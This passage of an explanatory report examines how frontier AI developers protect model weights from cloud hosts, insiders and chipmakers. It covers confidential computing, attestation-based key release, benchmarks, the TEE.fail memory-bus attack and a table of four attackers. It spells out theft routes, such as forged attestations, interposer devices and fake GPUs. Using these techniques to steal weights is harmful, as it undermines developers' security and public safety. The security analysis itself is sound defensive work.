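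The same report describes ten security controls, including a second employee's approval for access to the weights, limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and hourly logins for people with special privileges. Most of them govern people and devices that log in through Anthropic's accounts, so they should do a lot to stop a criminal with a stolen password but much less to stop a host, which can reach the hardware without logging in. Another control prevents anyone from writing the weights to storage outside Anthropic's secure area, but it relies on the cloud's policy software, which the host runs. Anthropic redacted some details of its controls, so it may have stronger protections against hosts than the public version shows.

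Hosts also have to accept contractual terms. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must maintain a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications. Audits can expose careless practices that would help a lone employee or an outside hacker, but they are less likely to reveal a single theft that senior managers ordered and concealed.

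By August 2026 Anthropic was more openly worried about its growing number of sites. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic warned in that month's risk report that new computing capacity was coming online at providers whose security varied in maturity. It also expected the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closed off other ways to misuse its models. It said that no frontier developer could yet protect its weights against sophisticated insiders or states using novel chains of unknown software flaws.

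For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4. Under this recommendation, developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, so each could qualify for this exemption while holding Claude's weights. The exemption would make sense if inspectors could detect a stolen model, but no regime with that power exists yet. The policy is stricter about a developer's own staff, recommending controls that would restrain even the chief executive.

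OpenAI also treated the host as a possible weak point in a 2024 post on secure infrastructure. It called for weights that only authorized processors could decrypt, and for isolation strong enough that a weakness at the infrastructure provider could not expose a developer's models. Google runs its Gemini models in its own datacenters, so a dishonest technician there is an insider for Gemini even in the narrow sense, but a supplier's employee for Claude. Google's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend security for models with dangerous capabilities.

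## Whether confidential computing removes the need to trust the host

A developer would have much less reason to worry about a dishonest cloud host if the host could run a model without being able to read its weights. Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a computer has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and whoever controls the machine can usually read them at that point. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for large models.

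With confidential computing, the computer still decrypts the weights, but only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read.

### How the weights reach the chip

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could serve a model this way. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. On a server with Nvidia's H100 GPUs, the process would go roughly as follows:

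1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted files in the host's storage. It keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's software never receives. The GPU starts in its own protected mode after checking that Nvidia signed its firmware.
3. The processor and the GPU each sign an attestation, a report of the hardware and software they are running. The reports contain fingerprints of the software, which change if anyone alters it.
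4. The key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with those the developer has approved. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them in protected memory of its own.

The host's software carries all messages between the virtual machine and the key server, but it can't read the server's reply. The virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys and includes the public key in its signed report. The key server encrypts its reply with that public key, and the matching private key never leaves the TEE.

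An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the approved program contains a hidden function that sends the weights elsewhere, the key server will still release the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone involved to be able to audit the source code. They also suggest reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the resulting files are identical. Otherwise, whoever compiles the program could add a leak that isn't in the source.

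### What the H100 protects

The H100 is part of Nvidia's first generation of GPUs with confidential computing. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* promises protection against a host administrator who tries to read the virtual machine's memory and against an attacker who looks for unencrypted weights on a disk. It excludes physical attacks, side channels (indirect clues such as timing), faulty code inside the virtual machine, and a dishonest administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

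In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM and Ohio State University tested the H100 from the position of a hostile host. They scanned about 4.2 million positions in the control registers, where software reads and changes the GPU's settings. With protection off, 7.94 percent of the positions returned a value, compared with 0.02 percent (1,042 positions) with protection on. The researchers couldn't tell what all of these 1,042 were for, because Nvidia doesn't publish the documentation.

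The researchers also recorded traffic between the processor and the GPU. A host could see some details of the commands and estimate the size of some transfers from their timing. It might also be able to repeat or reorder certain commands. The researchers reported no leak of weights. However, weights travel through CUDA, which makes it the most important path for theft, and the researchers could check it least because parts of it are closed-source.

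The H100's protection also depends on the CPU, which must have its own TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The virtual machine on the CPU holds the decrypted weights before the GPU does, and it controls the GPU's settings. An attacker who breaks the CPU's protection can therefore get the weights without attacking the GPU.

The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory. The memory shares a package with the processor cores, and opening the package to probe the connections would probably destroy the chip. The links between GPUs are easier to reach, and on H100s they carry data unencrypted. A frontier model needs many GPUs, so it depends on these links, but they mostly carry intermediate results because each GPU keeps its own share of the weights. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links. Nvidia also plans to let the GPU read the virtual machine's protected memory directly,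 which would remove the extra round of encryption in step 5, but in early 2026 its software still used the older method.

### The cost in speed

Estimates of the slowdown vary a lot. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two fairly small models on a single H100 in Google's cloud. With confidential computing on, the first word took 22 percent longer to arrive from one model and 28 percent longer from the other. Total output fell by about 15 and 17 percent. The Mozilla researchers had switched off Secure Boot, so their figures are for a setup that wasn't fully secured.

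*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a much smaller performance loss on a server with eight newer B200 GPUs. Protection reduced output by 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent with standard software. Most of that difference arose because each command the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands together reduced the slowdown to 4 percent.

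Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing services, so an independent test of the same setup would be useful. If their figures hold, the slowdown is a weak reason for a developer with good engineers to leave the weights it serves to customers unprotected. Protecting training is more expensive. Training ran 10 to 13 percent slower in their tests because the GPUs exchange far more data, and that is a large expense on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

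### The case for using it

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step in protecting weights, and many of them raised it independently. SL4 includes it only "when available", because RAND didn't consider the technology ready for production in mid-2024.

Confidential computing is attractive because it takes access to the weights away from many people at once, and few other defenses work against both insiders and suppliers. The host's administrators and support staff lose access, as does a hacker who takes over the host's operating system. The developer's own engineers can lose it too, since nobody needs to log in to the TEE for the model to answer customers.

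Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize RAND's conditions for confidential computing. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must include protections against physical attacks, the encryption key for the weights must be created and stored inside the TEE, and someone must audit and sign the code in advance. Nvidia's list of exclusions suggests that its current chips don't meet the first condition.

The second condition makes the key server harder to build. The simplest choice is the host's own key service, but then the host can reach the key, and a thief who takes over the developer's cloud account can change the rules to give themselves access. A developer can avoid both problems by running the key server on its own machines, but it then has to build and defend the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 effectively requires a third option, a key server inside the TEE. Some current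 TEEs have no permanent storage, so such a server might have to stay on indefinitely to avoid losing the key.

### Who uses it

Companies have adopted confidential computing mostly to protect customers' data. In September 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere added it to Model Vault, a service that gives each business customer its own copy of a model. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere says this guarantees that neither it nor the cloud provider can see what customers type. Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can check it. The same design could hide Cohere's weights from the cloud provider, but Cohere's models aren't among the most capable.

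Google and Apple also have TEE-based systems, mainly to protect users' privacy, but they run them in datacenters they control. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for an open system of this kind, criticizes Google's as difficult to verify because its code is closed. It describes the paper from Pattern Labs and Anthropic as a high-level overview with no deployable software.

Anthropic's public design therefore doesn't show how Claude's weights are protected at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says Anthropic is probably building a system of this kind, and puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027 at about 70 percent. This is one writer's forecast about private services for users, and a developer could launch such a service while still serving most customers from ordinary machines.

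### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the processors that confidential computing relies on. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard type, and records the traffic between them. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but this team built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

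The recorded data is encrypted deterministically, so if the processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is identical. An observer can notice these repeats without decrypting anything. When a program signs a message, the values it fetches from memory depend on its secret key, so the pattern of repeats can reveal the key. The researchers recovered an Intel attestation key by watching a single signature. Intel used stronger memory encryption in earlier chips but changed the method to raise the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

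With the stolen key, the researchers could sign false reports for an unprotected machine. They could also present a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, so work on their GPU passed Nvidia's check while running unprotected. They demonstrated this on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and on a chat interface for a language model, and did not try to steal frontier weights. But a developer's key server that relied on the same checks would send its key to a machine whose operator could read everything.

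The attacker needs physical access to a server. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the core of its operating system. Both are hard for an outsider to get, but a cloud host has them already. The server doesn't have to be the one that holds the weights. A stolen key can sign reports for any machine, so an attacker could buy a server with a suitable processor and extract its key in private.

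Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier. According to Intel (2025), they worked on an older generation of its processors with DDR4 memory. Intel said TEE.fail didn't change its position that its guarantees don't cover such physical attacks. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no fix. Intel has indicated that it can't update the memory encryption in existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to keep working for the foreseeable future.

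Some users of TEEs have responded by releasing secrets only to processors in a known datacenter, or only to individual processors on an approved list. A list would stop an attacker who extracts a key from a server bought elsewhere, but it protects much less against a dishonest host, which owns the approved processors and the building they are in. The researchers advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", although confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

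### Four attackers

Suppose four people want the weights of a model that a developer serves from Blackwell GPUs in a host's datacenter. The developer keeps its key server on its own premises and has approved one version of the program that runs the model.

| Attacker | Does the scheme stop them? | Main remaining route |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineer | On these servers, yes | Copies made during training, or the key server's rules |
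| The host's administrator | Usually | An unpatched flaw in the processor's protection |
| The host's technician, with physical access | If working alone, probably | A TEE.fail-style attack with an administrator's help |
| Someone holding a chipmaker's signing key | No, if the host cooperates | A false chip that passes the check |

An engineer can't log in to the trusted execution environment (TEE), but the confidential computing scheme protects the weights only on the servers that answer customers. The weights existed unencrypted before the developer prepared them for the host, and forgotten copies may remain. An engineer who can edit the key server's rules can also approve a program that leaks the weights. Requiring several people to approve each change would help, as would training inside a TEE.

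The administrator can copy the encrypted files but can't use them without the key. If they alter the program, its fingerprint changes and the key server won't release the key. They might start an old version with a known flaw, which works if the developer forgot to remove that version from the approved list. Researchers also keep finding ways to attack the processors' protection through software alone. Gu and colleagues cite several against both Intel's and AMD's TEEs, including a 2026 attack called TELESCOPE that uses Intel's performance counters to leak encrypted data. Intel and AMD can usually fix such flaws with updates, and a key server can reject machines that haven't installed them, but an administrator who learns of a flaw before it is fixed still has time to use it.

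The technician gains nothing by removing a disk, because the files on it are encrypted. Attaching a device to the memory isn't enough either without control of the operating system, which a technician may not have. The host's leaders, however, could assign one employee to each part of the job. Confidential computing would still make their theft harder, because they could no longer simply order an administrator to copy the weights. They would need physical work on a server, and more people would know about it. The key server might also log an unusual request, but too late to prevent the theft, because one release of the key is enough.

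Each GPU proves its identity through a chain of certificates that ends with Nvidia, so someone with the right Nvidia signing key could certify a fake GPU. If the host connected the fake to a genuine virtual machine, the virtual machine would send it the weights. Nvidia also runs the services that list the correct fingerprints for its firmware and the certificates it has revoked, so a developer that relies on those services has no independent way to detect the fake.

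Confidential computing moves much of the trust from the host to the chipmaker. This probably benefits a developer that uses Nvidia GPUs at Microsoft, because far fewer people should have access to a chipmaker's signing keys than to a host's servers. But the chipmaker is a supplier too, and a single stolen key could threaten every developer that uses its chips. Confidential computing also helps less when the host makes the chips. Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and for those it would still have to trust the host to vouch for the hardware.

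### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer that uses several hosts needs a consistent way to state who may receive its key. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has proposed an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. Imran Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the manifest keeps the conditions for releasing the key alongside the model. Each release applies to one running copy of the serving software, and a change in a single fingerprint can change whether the key is released. In Siddique's example, a business customer runs a developer's confidential model on its own machines, so it takes the place of the cloud host.

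The standard could prevent some ordinary mistakes, such as leaving an outdated program on the approved list at one of three hosts. It could also let outsiders check a developer's rules without seeing its weights. But according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips. Such a test can show that the software applies the rules correctly to the reports it receives, but not that the reports are true. A report signed with a key stolen through TEE.fail would meet the manifest's conditions unless they also limited release to particular processors. Siddique writes that an open format needs independent implementations. A test on real hardware, with someone trying to forge the evidence, would be even more informative.
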